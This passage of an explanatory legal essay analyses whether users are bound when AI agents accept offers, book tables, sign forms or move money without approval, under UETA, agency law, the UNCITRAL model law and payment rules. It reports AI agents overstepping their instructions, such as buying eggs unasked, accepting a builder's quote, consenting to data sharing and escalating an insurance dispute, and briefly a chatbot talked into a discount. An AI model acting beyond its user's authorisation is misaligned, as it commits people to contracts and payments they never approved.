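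The enacted text is narrower than that. The words about awareness appear in the paragraph on two electronic agents dealing with each other, as when Maria's agent books a table through a restaurant's software. The paragraph on an electronic agent dealing with an individual, such as the builder, omits them. A court would probably treat the two situations alike, since the comment about intention applies to both. Otherwise Maria could plead ignorance against a builder who reads his own email but not against one whose software reads it for him.

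The larger gap is that section 14 does not establish whose act the acceptance was. The phrase "electronic agents of the parties" presupposes that someone has already matched each agent's action to a party. The section also provides only that a contract *may* be formed, and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. Maria therefore gains little by arguing that she didn't know, and does better to argue that accepting the offer wasn't her act. The court has to decide that question under section 9 and the common law.

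The comment about intention helps Maria somewhat. If intention flows from the use of the machine, it is hard to see how an intention to hire anyone could arise when she used it only to ask for a price. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a stricter view. As TinyFish summarises their argument, contract law goes by outward signs of agreement, so someone who deploys an AI agent to make contracts can't escape them by pleading ignorance. Maria didn't deploy hers to make contracts, so their argument applies to her only if connecting the mailbox amounts to deploying the agent for whatever it may send.

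TinyFish also describes a working-group memorandum, sent to the drafters of UETA in 1999, that proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts while keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final Act contains no such list. It has a narrow rule on errors in section 10 and leaves the rest to other law. Under the proposal, Maria would have claimed lack of authority, and Geoffrey Fowler could have claimed malfunction over his eggs, since OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake. A defence of unpredictable operation would be hard to limit today, because users can rarely predict exactly what an AI agent will write. Few businesses would deal with AI agents if that were enough to cancel a contract.

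### What the builder could reasonably believe

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines an agreement as a "manifestation of mutual assent". The builder made a definite offer and got a clear yes from his customer's address. Under contract law, he usually doesn't have to investigate further.

The best objection would be that the builder knew, or should have noticed, that Maria hadn't approved the email. If it had ended with a line stating that an AI assistant wrote it and can't accept offers, he could not reasonably have treated it as her acceptance. A strange price or an answer to a question he hadn't asked might also have made a careful builder phone her. But in most unnoticed commitments, the message looks normal and passes every technical check.

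If a human assistant had sent the email, the builder's rights would depend on the assistant's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the rules that US courts commonly follow. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. The principal need not have put that authority into words. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who is told to send a document by overnight mail and may choose the courier. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may have to pay the extra $50.

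By this standard, Maria's AI agent had no actual authority to hire the builder, because finding out a price does not require accepting an offer. The consultant who told her agent in March to accept a client's meeting requests is in a worse position, because she gave it that authority and did not withdraw it by forgetting the instruction. Jack Luo's dating profile falls in between, since he had told his agent to join platforms. In each case a court would need to adapt the test, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and could ask what a sensible person with the same instruction would have understood.

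### Apparent authority and the email address

An agent without actual authority can still bind the principal through apparent authority. According to DeMott in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, for this to happen the recipient must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal conveyed. DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was in charge of drafting the Restatement.

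She discusses a 2006 case in which Albert Arillotta emailed the railway company CSX, offering to buy old railcars as scrap. He used a recoveryexpress.com address. Recovery Express had given it to him, and let him use its office, because its officers had an interest in his firm. He took the railcars apart and carted them away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held that the address showed some connection with the company but not that Arillotta could buy railcars for it. Otherwise, any employee with a company email address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president could.

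This reasoning protects the user of an AI agent that writes from its own address. If such an agent tells the builder that it works for Maria, that claim alone doesn't create apparent authority. Apparent authority requires words or conduct from Maria, such as telling the builder that her assistant would arrange the work or paying for earlier jobs it had arranged. A company that puts a chatbot on its own website has done much more to invite reliance. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers apparent authority in a case where a customer persuaded a shop's chatbot to provide an 80% discount code.

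Once a user has invited someone to rely on an agent, limits that person can't see offer the user little protection. DeMott gives the example of a 1917 lawsuit against Thomas Edison's company, whose agent hired singers for recitals. The company had authorised him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised it unconditionally, as was normal in the trade. The company had to keep his promise because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction. If Maria told the builder to settle everything with her AI agent, a $2,000 limit in the agent's settings would probably not help her unless the agent had shown the builder that limit.

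Apparent authority fits less well when the AI agent writes from Maria's own mailbox. The builder thinks she wrote the email herself, not that someone with authority wrote it for her. He doesn't need the doctrine if the court attributes the email to her under section 9. Otherwise, he could lose on the wording of the rule even though he had better reason to trust the email than CSX had. A court could avoid this odd result by treating her decision to connect the agent to her mailbox as the conduct that misled him.

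*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that people who want to escape an agent's contract usually argue that they never had an agent or that the agent exceeded its authority. Some of them are lying. DeMott points out that apparent authority also helps recipients when the agent did have authority but the principal regrets the deal and denies it. AI agents make such denials easier. A user who later finds a cheaper builder could blame the software, and the user holds the instructions and logs that would expose the lie. Courts therefore have a strong practical reason to be wary of excusing users who say they didn't know.

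### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

The Restatement doesn't apply its rules on authority to software, because only a person can be an agent in law. A person here means anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, which includes a company but not a program. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, agency law leaves the user in the same position as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

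In particular, she rejects comparing a program to an employee on a frolic, the legal term for going off on business of one's own. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm the employee does on a frolic, but a program has no business of its own.

Powell recounts in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement puts animals in the same class as objects and that its notes cite court cases about dogs. Suppose a man trains his dog to fetch beer and arranges with the corner shop that whenever the dog arrives with an empty bag, the shopkeeper will put in six cans and charge his account. After a year, the dog starts going without being sent, and the man gets a bill for three extra bags.

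The man can't argue that the dog exceeded its authority, because a dog is not a person. Whether he owes depends on what he himself conveyed to the shopkeeper. By making the arrangement and paying earlier bills, he conveyed that the dog arriving with the bag meant an order. The extra trips looked like all the others, so he probably owes for them. He would have a better case if the dog had come five times in one afternoon, because the shopkeeper should then have phoned him. If the dog had gone to a different shop, the man would probably owe nothing for the beer, because he had conveyed nothing to that shopkeeper.

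An AI agent with access to a mailbox is much harder to confine than the dog with the bag. Only one shopkeeper knew what the dog's arrival meant, whereas anyone who receives an email from Maria's address will take it as hers. The builder can't tell whether she asked the agent to send it. On the instrument view, the email therefore probably binds her, at least if the work and price are ordinary.

### The case for treating an AI agent like a human one

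Maria might do better under agency rules, because a principal isn't responsible for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Some scholars would apply these rules to software by analogy. Kolt names Chopra and White, and Scherer, among those who challenge the Restatement's position. He suggests that the case for agency rules may grow stronger as software becomes more autonomous. His own article uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents raise, but doesn't examine whether that law applies to AI agents.

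Powell goes further and wants the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons. He argues that the Restatement's drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions, and that the words "at present" leave room for software that can handle events its makers did not anticipate. Current AI agents fit that description better than most software did when the Restatement appeared. But the Restatement's definition of a person requires the capacity to owe a debt, and being able to handle unanticipated events doesn't show that capacity.

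*Machines Without Principals* uses HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that a machine that defies its instructions is no longer anyone's agent. Under DeMott's view of malfunctions, Maria could not use this argument to claim that her AI agent stopped being hers when it accepted the offer. The argument also fits few real incidents, because the agents in them were mostly finishing a job in a way their users hadn't wanted, as when Operator bought eggs for a man who had only asked about them.

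Other scholars think the analogy creates more problems than it solves. Kolt quotes Bellia, who thinks the resulting relationship "would be unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". He also quotes Bayern, who believes agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by algorithms. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and have engineers build the limits into the software. They doubt that rules written for people will work on software, which does not respond to penalties as a human agent does.

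The analogy between a software agent and a human assistant is weakest on compensation. A human assistant who accepted the builder's offer without authority might have to compensate him, but software has no money to do so. If the law released Maria because her agent had exceeded its authority, the builder would bear the loss unless he could recover it from the company that made the agent.

### The UN model law and unexpected actions

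The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for countries that want to enact it (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country does so. The Model Law is more direct than UETA about who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to deny this.

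Maria might rely on the words "for that purpose", since she used her AI agent to get a price. That argument is difficult under the guide, which says a court should look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user doesn't need to have known about the individual operations. The rule does not decide whether the user is liable, which the guide leaves to other law.

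Article 8, which countries may include or omit, offers the user a way out. The recipient can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the recipient knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The guide records that, during the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one where the user, knowing of it from the start, would have refused the contract or wanted fundamentally different terms. Maria's fence would meet that description. But the first condition depends on what she could *reasonably* have expected, and after a year of news about AI agents overstepping, a court might find that she could have expected this. She fails the second condition in any case, because the builder had no reason for suspicion. Article 8 helps when an order is obviously odd, such as a thousand pizzas for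 a one-bedroom flat, but not when the agent sends a plausible email, as AI agents generally do.

The table shows how the approaches would probably treat variations on the fence. These are predictions from the rules and not decided cases.

| What the AI agent does | As Maria's instrument | Agency rules by analogy | UNCITRAL model law with article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $2,400 from her mailbox | Binds her | Binds her only if connecting the mailbox counts as her signal to the builder | The builder can rely on it |
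| Accepts from its own address, though she has never dealt with the builder | Binds her only if he can prove the software was hers and had reason to trust it | Does not bind her | Counts as her act, but he may have had reason to doubt that she expected it |
| Accepts $24,000 for the same fence | The law of mistake may release her | The price should have made him doubt the agent's authority | He can't rely on it if he should have known |
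| Accepts under a standing permission she has forgotten | Binds her | Binds her, since she never withdrew the authority | The builder can rely on it, since she could have expected it |

The approaches differ most on ordinary emails sent from the user's own mailbox, which are also what personal AI agents produce most easily.

### Whose knowledge counts

Both article 8 and the law of mistake depend on what the recipient knew. If the recipient also used software, there may be no person who knew anything. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*.

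Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off market prices. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had entered for such an event, 10 bitcoin for one ether. Quoine's system closed other customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

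Quoine argued that the other customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. The programs couldn't know anything, so the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not foreseen that anyone would trade at the fallback price by mistake, and B2C2 won. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

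The majority's approach works for a restaurant's booking system, which does what its programmers set it to do, but it works less well for AI agents. As TinyFish notes, the court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. If the builder used an AI agent to answer his customers, the programmers would be employees of a large AI company who had never heard of him or his prices. A court couldn't tell from what they knew whether he took advantage of Maria's mistake. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply, because it doesn't require tracing the output back to a human decision.

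TinyFish calls the Singapore decision the closest thing to a real test of these questions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a review of US law on AI shopping agents, cites no ruling on a contract that such an agent made for a consumer. It concludes only that these agents can "probably" enter into binding transactions. Small disputes often end in a refund or an unpublished decision, so courts may have already dealt with some without setting a precedent. Until a higher court rules, the premises about attribution and unawareness rest largely on a 1999 comment about machines that reorder stock.

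### A vague reply, an accepted meeting and a false form

Suppose Maria's AI agent had answered the builder with only "Sounds good, thanks!" Under section 9 of UETA, the effect of a message depends on its context. If the builder had written "I can do it for $2,400 from Monday, shall I order the timber?", a reasonable builder would take the reply as a yes. If he had written only that such jobs usually cost two or three thousand, there would be no definite offer to accept, and the reply wouldn't commit Maria to anything. AI models often open an answer with a friendly phrase like this. Even if the agent's log showed that it meant only to acknowledge the message, that wouldn't help Maria, because the builder couldn't see the log.

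Accepting a meeting rarely creates a contract. The consultant's client expects her on Tuesday but has promised nothing in return for her attendance. UETA doesn't change this, because it removes objections to electronic contracts without turning other arrangements into contracts. It also covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings, so it doesn't apply to a dinner with friends.

The answer changes if the parties already have a contract. If the consultant has agreed to attend meetings at times the two sides set by email, her AI agent's acceptance sets the time, and she may break the contract by not attending. The UNCITRAL model law covers this situation because it applies to automated actions that carry out an existing contract as well as those that form a new one.

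Cancellation fees raise another difficulty when the user has never seen the terms. Jason Yeh's restaurant wanted $200 under a condition that only his AI agent could have seen. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent learns on the job. If the software is only an instrument, there is no agent's knowledge to attribute to the user, and the restaurant has to argue that displaying the terms to whoever used the site was enough. TinyFish describes an experiment in which an AI agent, told to subscribe to a creator on a mock website, also consented to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising because it had inferred that this step was required. The website would have recorded consent to both, although the user had authorised only the subscription.

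A user's unawareness does matter when an agent gives a false answer on a form. Suppose Maria asks her AI agent to apply for home insurance. The agent answers "no" to a question about earlier water damage, although a pipe burst in her kitchen two years ago, and signs in her name. Under the E-SIGN definition published by GovInfo, an electronic signature requires a person's "intent to sign the record". Maria never saw this record, but a court would probably infer that intent from her request for an application. It would have less reason to do so if she had asked only for a price comparison.

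If the signature counts, the insurer issued the policy on the basis of a false answer. In many places it can cancel the policy or reject a claim over an important misstatement, even an innocent one, so Maria could lose her cover. Fraud generally requires that a person knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Maria didn't know what the form said, but the insurer could argue that she showed she didn't care by letting software answer questions about her house and never reading the answers. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind when an automated system acts, but left the question to judges. If Maria reads the form the following week and lets the answer stand, her state of mind becomes much easier to establish.

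## Undoing an unnoticed commitment in law

Suppose Maria finds in her sent mail on Sunday evening that her AI agent has hired the builder, who is due the next morning. She could tell him there is no contract, because the email was not her act or because he had no good reason to read it as a yes. If she loses on attribution and contract formation, she could argue that the contract rests on a mistake. For some purchases, the law lets a buyer cancel without giving a reason. If money has left her account, she could also tell her bank that she never authorised the payment.

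The fact that an AI agent acted without asking the user could help support any of these four claims, but each claim has its own conditions and time limit.

| Claim | What the user has to show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract was formed | The act was not the user's, or a reasonable recipient would not have taken it as agreement | None fixed, but silence after discovery can count as consent |
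| The contract rests on a mistake | A serious mistake whose risk the user does not bear, and which the recipient should have noticed or which makes enforcement grossly unfair | None fixed, but the user has to act promptly after discovery |
| The user can cancel without a reason | A law or the seller's own terms allow it for this kind of contract | Usually 14 days for online purchases in the EU |
| The payment was unauthorised | Under US rules, someone without authority made it and the user got no benefit from it | Usually 60 days after the bank sends the statement |

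A refund from Maria's card company does not cancel the contract, and the builder can still sue her for the deposit. If she thinks there is no contract, she should tell him that she never agreed to the job, rather than write "Sorry, I have to cancel", which suggests that there was an agreement to cancel.

### Whose error section 10 of UETA covers

Many US discussions of AI shopping rely on section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which on a popular reading lets users cancel their own AI agent's mistakes. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine an AI agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They advise companies that the customer can reverse such a purchase if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise thinks that people may undo their AI agents' transactions if they had no chance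 to prevent or correct an error.

This would be strong protection for users. Operator gave Geoffrey Fowler no chance to stop the egg order, so he could have sent the eggs back and demanded his $31.43. But the enacted text, as in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, sets five conditions:

1. An individual makes an error while dealing with the electronic agent of another person.
2. That electronic agent did not give the individual an opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
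3. On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other person about it and explains that they did not intend to be bound.
4. The individual takes reasonable steps to return anything received, or destroys it if the other person asks for that.
5. The individual has not used what they received or benefited from it.

The rule fits someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website that accepts the order immediately. Its first condition requires an "error made by the individual" and an electronic agent "of another person". The mug purchase meets neither requirement, because the customer's own software made the error. UETA's official comment confirms that the rule is limited to human error. It calls a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error" and leaves such mistakes mainly to the ordinary law of mistake.

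The Future of Privacy Forum quotes the second condition as an opportunity to correct "[an] error". The statute's wording is "the error", which refers to the individual's own error. The organisation adds that the right exists even if the user made the error, but under the statute it exists only if the user made it.

The popular reading is more plausible if the "other person" is the company that runs the AI agent. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for 100 mugs when he means ten, and it orders them without showing him the basket. He has made an error in dealing with that company's software, and he may well be able to cancel if the company also sells the mugs. His case is harder if a separate shop sells them, because section 10 covers only errors in a transmission "between parties to a transaction", and the shop did nothing wrong. The drafters wanted to give businesses a reason to add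 confirmation screens to their own software, and a shop can't add one to an AI agent that somebody else runs. Even on this reading, the rule covers only the customer's own mistake, not an agent's failure to follow a clear instruction.

Stern and Greenwood are right that a company can't remove the protection with a disclaimer, because the section forbids the parties to vary it by agreement. Their advice to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final is also sound whichever reading is correct, because a customer who has done so usually has no unnoticed commitment to undo.

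They also describe the law as "largely untested". They ask whether any purchase by an AI agent would be final before the user had a chance to review it, and how long a reasonable review period would be. These questions are a good reason to doubt the broad reading, because a shop can't see whether the customer's software asked for approval and so would never know when a sale was final.

### Different wording in Nevada and Maine

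Small changes that state legislatures make to section 10 when they enact the model law affect whether it could help the user of an AI agent. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* leaves out the words "by the individual". The Maine Statutes refer to the electronic agent of "a person" instead of "another person".

| State | Whose error counts | Whose software the error involves |
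|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | The individual's | Another person's |
| Nevada | Not specified | Another person's |
| Maine | The individual's | Any person's, perhaps including the individual's own |

A Nevada user could argue that an AI agent's error qualifies if the agent made it while dealing with a shop's software. The shop would answer that its site displayed a confirmation page, which gave the buyer an opportunity to correct the error. But only the AI agent saw that page, and the drafters' comment describes a screen that shows the information to the individual. A Nevada court might also interpret the statute as if it included the missing words, because UETA requires courts to keep the law uniform among the states.

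In Maine, the change could help someone who mistypes an instruction to their own AI agent, but it doesn't help someone whose agent bought something they had only asked about, because the individual must still be the one who made the error.

Another paragraph of section 10, which covers machine errors as well as human ones, may be more useful. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Under UETA, calling back to confirm is such a procedure. Suppose Maria and the builder had agreed that he would phone her before starting any job over $500. If he skipped the call, she could argue that the call would have revealed her AI agent's error.

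Even this argument might fail, because a court might not regard what Maria's AI agent did as an error in transmission. The drafters' example is a computer that changes an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, whereas the agent agreed to a job Maria had never ordered. The parties also need to have agreed on the procedure beforehand, which a regular supplier might do but a restaurant taking a first booking won't.

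### When a mistake undoes the contract

Where section 10 gives no special right, the user has to rely on the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood describe the test in section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and affect the bargain in a way that materially harms that party, and the party must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

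This test is hard to apply to an unnoticed commitment. The law of mistake usually deals with someone who decides to make a contract because of a false belief. Maria never decided to make a contract; she falsely believed that her AI agent was only asking for a price. A court could treat the agent's error as her own, but it would then have to attribute an assumption to the software. Alternatively, it could treat her belief about what the agent was doing as the basic assumption.

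The question of who bears the risk is harder for her. Stern and Greenwood ask whether customers accept the risk just by using AI agents, because everyone now knows that agents sometimes disregard instructions. The Restatement also places the risk on a person who knows that their information is limited but treats it as sufficient. Someone who lets an AI agent send email without approval, after a warning that its checks can miss risky actions, nearly fits that description. A user whose agent normally asks first, as Operator was supposed to, has a better argument that they did not accept the risk.

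Even if Maria doesn't bear the risk, she still has to show that the builder should have noticed the mistake or that holding her to the contract would be grossly unfair. The builder received a clear acceptance of an ordinary price, so she would probably lose on both points. In an example from Stern and Greenwood, the recipient has more reason for suspicion. A customer needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, but her AI agent books a hotel in Paris, France. If the agent also leaves the hotel a note saying she is coming for the conference in Texas, the hotel arguably has reason to know that something is wrong.

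The same reasoning can lead to different results for different purchases. A shop has little reason to question an order for 100 mugs, which might come from a café. Two identical orders for a games console from the same customer within a minute look more like an error. The law of mistake is therefore most useful when an AI agent does something odd.

There is no fixed deadline, but delay weakens the claim. If Maria phones the builder on Sunday evening, he has bought timber and turned down one job, and by Wednesday he has also done three days' work. A court that lets her undo the commitment can require her to compensate him for what he spent because he relied on the email, and she has to return anything she received.

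### How silence can make the act the user's own

Ratification means adopting an unauthorised act afterwards. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the act takes effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. A principal can ratify by saying so, or by acting in a way that makes sense only if they consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefit. If Maria watches the builder take down her old fence on Monday and says nothing, she has probably ratified the contract. If Fowler had known where his eggs came from and cooked them anyway, he would have had trouble disowning the purchase.

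A principal can ratify a commitment only if they know the important facts. A user who hasn't discovered a commitment can't ratify it, and a long delay before discovery doesn't by itself amount to consent. If a daily summary mentions "fence: builder confirmed", Maria may think the builder has confirmed a visit to measure the garden, so her silence is weak evidence that she accepts a $2,400 contract. But a user who realises that they don't know the details, and decides not to look, may be bound by them anyway.

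An AI agent can't ratify its own act on the user's behalf. If the builder writes "See you Monday" and Maria's agent answers "Great, thanks!", that reply is a second act Maria hasn't noticed. It may harm her, because it gives the builder more reason to rely on the first email.

Stern and Greenwood point out that giving customers a chance to correct an error also helps the company. A customer who could have corrected a purchase and chose not to has arguably adopted it. This argument is convincing if the customer read the notice, but less so if an AI agent bought something at 3 a.m. and gave its sleeping user ten minutes to press "undo", because she can't choose to accept a purchase she doesn't know about.

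A user also can't ratify only the good parts of a deal. Maria can't keep the price of $2,400 and reject the Monday start if both are part of the same agreement. Nor can she wait indefinitely to see whether the deal turns out well. If the builder withdraws before she ratifies, or circumstances change so much that holding him to the deal would be unfair, she can no longer ratify it.

Strictly speaking, a person can ratify only someone else's act. If an AI agent is merely the user's instrument, the email was Maria's own act and she has nothing to ratify. Her silence would still count against her, because a person who learns of a mistake and carries on with the contract loses the right to cancel it.

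### The insurance dispute an AI agent started

An OpenClaw user posting as Hormold reported that his AI agent "accidentally started a fight" with Lemonade Insurance after misinterpreting a response he had given. After the agent's email, Lemonade began to reinvestigate the case instead of rejecting it straight away. Hormold was pleased and thanked the AI in his post, which appears on OpenClaw's *Shoutouts*, a page of praise from its users.

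Hormold's account is only three sentences long, and later retellings differ from it. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes what appears to be the same case as an agent that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked. Hormold mentions an email, not a legal filing, and says the agent misread a response he had given. He may have intended some reply, but not a hostile one. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes an OpenClaw agent that escalated a dispute with an insurer, and adds that reconstructing what the agent had done and why wasn't straightforward.

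The email apparently didn't create a contract, because Hormold seems to have been arguing over a claim under a policy and the email challenged how the insurer was handling it. He could have written to Lemonade that his software had misunderstood him and that he withdrew the message, but he publicly welcomed the result instead. If he had read the email by then and let the investigation continue on that basis, he probably ratified it. Ratification doesn't generally require telling the recipient, so it matters little that he thanked the AI agent on social media rather than in a letter to Lemonade.

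Li, an actuarial consultant, considers it settled law that AI agents are tools whose actions are attributed to their owners. If so, the email was Hormold's from the start, and his thanks did not change that.

The content of the email matters more than his thanks, because a user who adopts a message takes responsibility for its claims as well as its effect. Suppose an AI agent told an insurer that a stolen bicycle was worth $3,000 when the owner had paid $1,200. If the owner read this, did not correct it and accepted a payment based on it, the insurer could accuse him of misrepresentation. He would have to correct the figure before the insurer relied on it to keep the new investigation without adopting the false price. Nothing in Hormold's account suggests that his agent's email contained a false statement.

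### Cancelling without a reason

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys from a business online or by phone can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether she or her AI agent made the mistake. If her agent ordered a camera lens, for example, she doesn't need to prove what she told it. She tells the shop that she is withdrawing, sends the lens back within 14 days of that, and usually pays the return postage. The shop has to refund the price and the standard delivery charge.

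The 14-day withdrawal period for goods starts when they arrive, and the buyer will usually learn of the purchase from the parcel. For services, the period starts when the contract is made, even if the consumer doesn't know about it. If an AI agent subscribes her to an online course on 1 March and the first charge appears on 1 April, the period has ended before she sees the charge.

If a business fails to tell a consumer about her right to withdraw, she gets up to 12 more months to do so. She might argue that she never received the information because only her AI agent saw it. But the business has to confirm the contract in a lasting form such as an email, and it will point out that the email reached her inbox. Her argument is weak if she let the agent archive her mail.

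Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function where the right to withdraw exists. The consumer presses a button labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, identifies the contract and confirms. The business must then send an acknowledgement with the date and time, which gives her proof that she acted within the 14 days. The function makes withdrawing much quicker but doesn't help her discover the contract. An AI agent could also press the button by mistake and cancel something its user wanted.

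Several of the right's many exceptions cover things people commonly ask AI agents to buy. Food that spoils quickly is exempt, so Fowler probably could not have returned fresh eggs in Paris either. Hotel rooms, car hire, restaurant meals and leisure events are exempt if the contract sets a specific date or period, because the business may be unable to fill a room or table it has held if the customer cancels late. Passenger transport is largely outside these rules too.

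A consumer can also lose the right by agreeing to immediate performance. With a film or an e-book, she loses it once the supply begins, if she has expressly consented to an immediate start and acknowledged that she will lose the right. Websites often obtain the consent and acknowledgement through a tick box, which an AI agent may tick while trying to finish a purchase. The consumer would then have to argue that the agent's tick was not her express consent, which raises the problem of attribution again.

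The United States has no general right of this kind for online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales at a buyer's home or a temporary location, not sales made entirely online or by phone. A separate federal rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel free of charge within that time, if they book at least a week before departure. Otherwise, American buyers depend on the seller's returns policy, which at many large shops is as generous as the European rule.

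### When a payment counts as unauthorised

In payment law, "unauthorised" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. A user who never approved a purchase may still have authorised the payment as far as the bank is concerned.

US consumers rely on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, for debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker with such access goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers they make before the consumer tells the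 bank.

This exclusion is a serious obstacle for anyone who has given an AI agent a bank login. Software is not a "person" under the regulation. If the agent is just the consumer's tool, then the consumer started the transfer and it can't be unauthorised. If the company running the agent counts as the person who started it, the consumer gave that company access. The consumer probably loses either way, even if she can prove that she asked the agent only to look for forgotten subscriptions.

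She is better protected against an intruder. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, so a thief who steals her password from the AI agent is not someone she gave it to. If the thief instead hijacks the agent and makes it send the money, the bank might argue that the transfer came through software she had given access. The better view is that she gave access to the agent's provider, not the thief.

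A consumer who discovers an unwanted transfer should disconnect the AI agent and immediately tell her bank that the agent no longer has permission. The notice won't recover the first payment, but it changes how the law treats the next one. She should report the error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. If her card or password is stolen, reporting the theft within two business days of discovering it limits her loss to $50, but reporting it later can leave her liable for $500 or more.

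The Act doesn't let a bank take these rights away by contract, so the Wells Fargo clause that treats an AI agent's instructions as the customer's own can't make a thief's transfer authorised. The clause adds little when the customer connected the AI agent herself, since Regulation E probably already counts that agent's transfers as authorised.

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Courts have often ruled against cardholders who lent a card and set limits on its use. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man let a business associate charge up to $500 to his card, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder had authorised the use, so the $50 cap did not apply. In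 *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court reached a similar result when a pilot who was supposed to buy fuel only for certain flights used the card for others.

An AI agent that exceeds a spending limit resembles the associate, and one that buys when it should only have searched resembles the pilot. But the associate and the pilot both had permission to buy something, while a user who asked only for information could argue that the AI agent had no permission to spend at all. That argument is stronger if the card was already stored on a shopping site, as Fowler's was, than if the user gave the agent the card for purchases.

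Credit card holders can also dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for goods or services they did not accept. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. The cardholder doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. The card networks run a separate chargeback system under their own rules, in which the customer's bank often has up to 120 days to reclaim the money from the merchant's bank. A merchant that loses a chargeback may still sue the customer.

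Evidence about the AI agent could become more important in these disputes. A signed payment mandate would show a bank what the user had approved. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies keep logs of what an agent did and why, partly to show that the user had authorised it. Users could cite the same logs to show that they hadn't, though this wouldn't change the rule on giving someone access.

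### The $200 table

The share of restaurants charging cancellation fees like Jason Yeh's $200 one rose from 4% in 2019 to 17% by 2024, according to WBUR's *The future of restaurants* (2024). What Yeh could do about the table Instinct booked for him depends on details Vogel doesn't give, such as when Yeh found out, which terms the booking page displayed and whether he had given Instinct a card.

The user could first argue that he had no contract with the restaurant, because he asked only for a search and never saw the terms. The restaurant would reply that it received a normal booking in his name through software he chose to use. If a court treats that software, Instinct, as his tool, he probably loses. His case is stronger if the booking page hid the fee, since an ordinary customer wouldn't have agreed to it either.

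A claim of mistake would be weaker. Restaurants receive bookings like this all day, so the staff had no reason to suspect an error, and a court is unlikely to find a $200 fee grossly unfair on its own. Section 10 of UETA doesn't help Yeh in its usual form, because Instinct, not Yeh, made the error. Under Nevada's wording, he could argue that an error by his AI agent counts. But if the site asked Instinct to confirm the booking, the restaurant would say it had given the chance to prevent or correct the error that the section requires.

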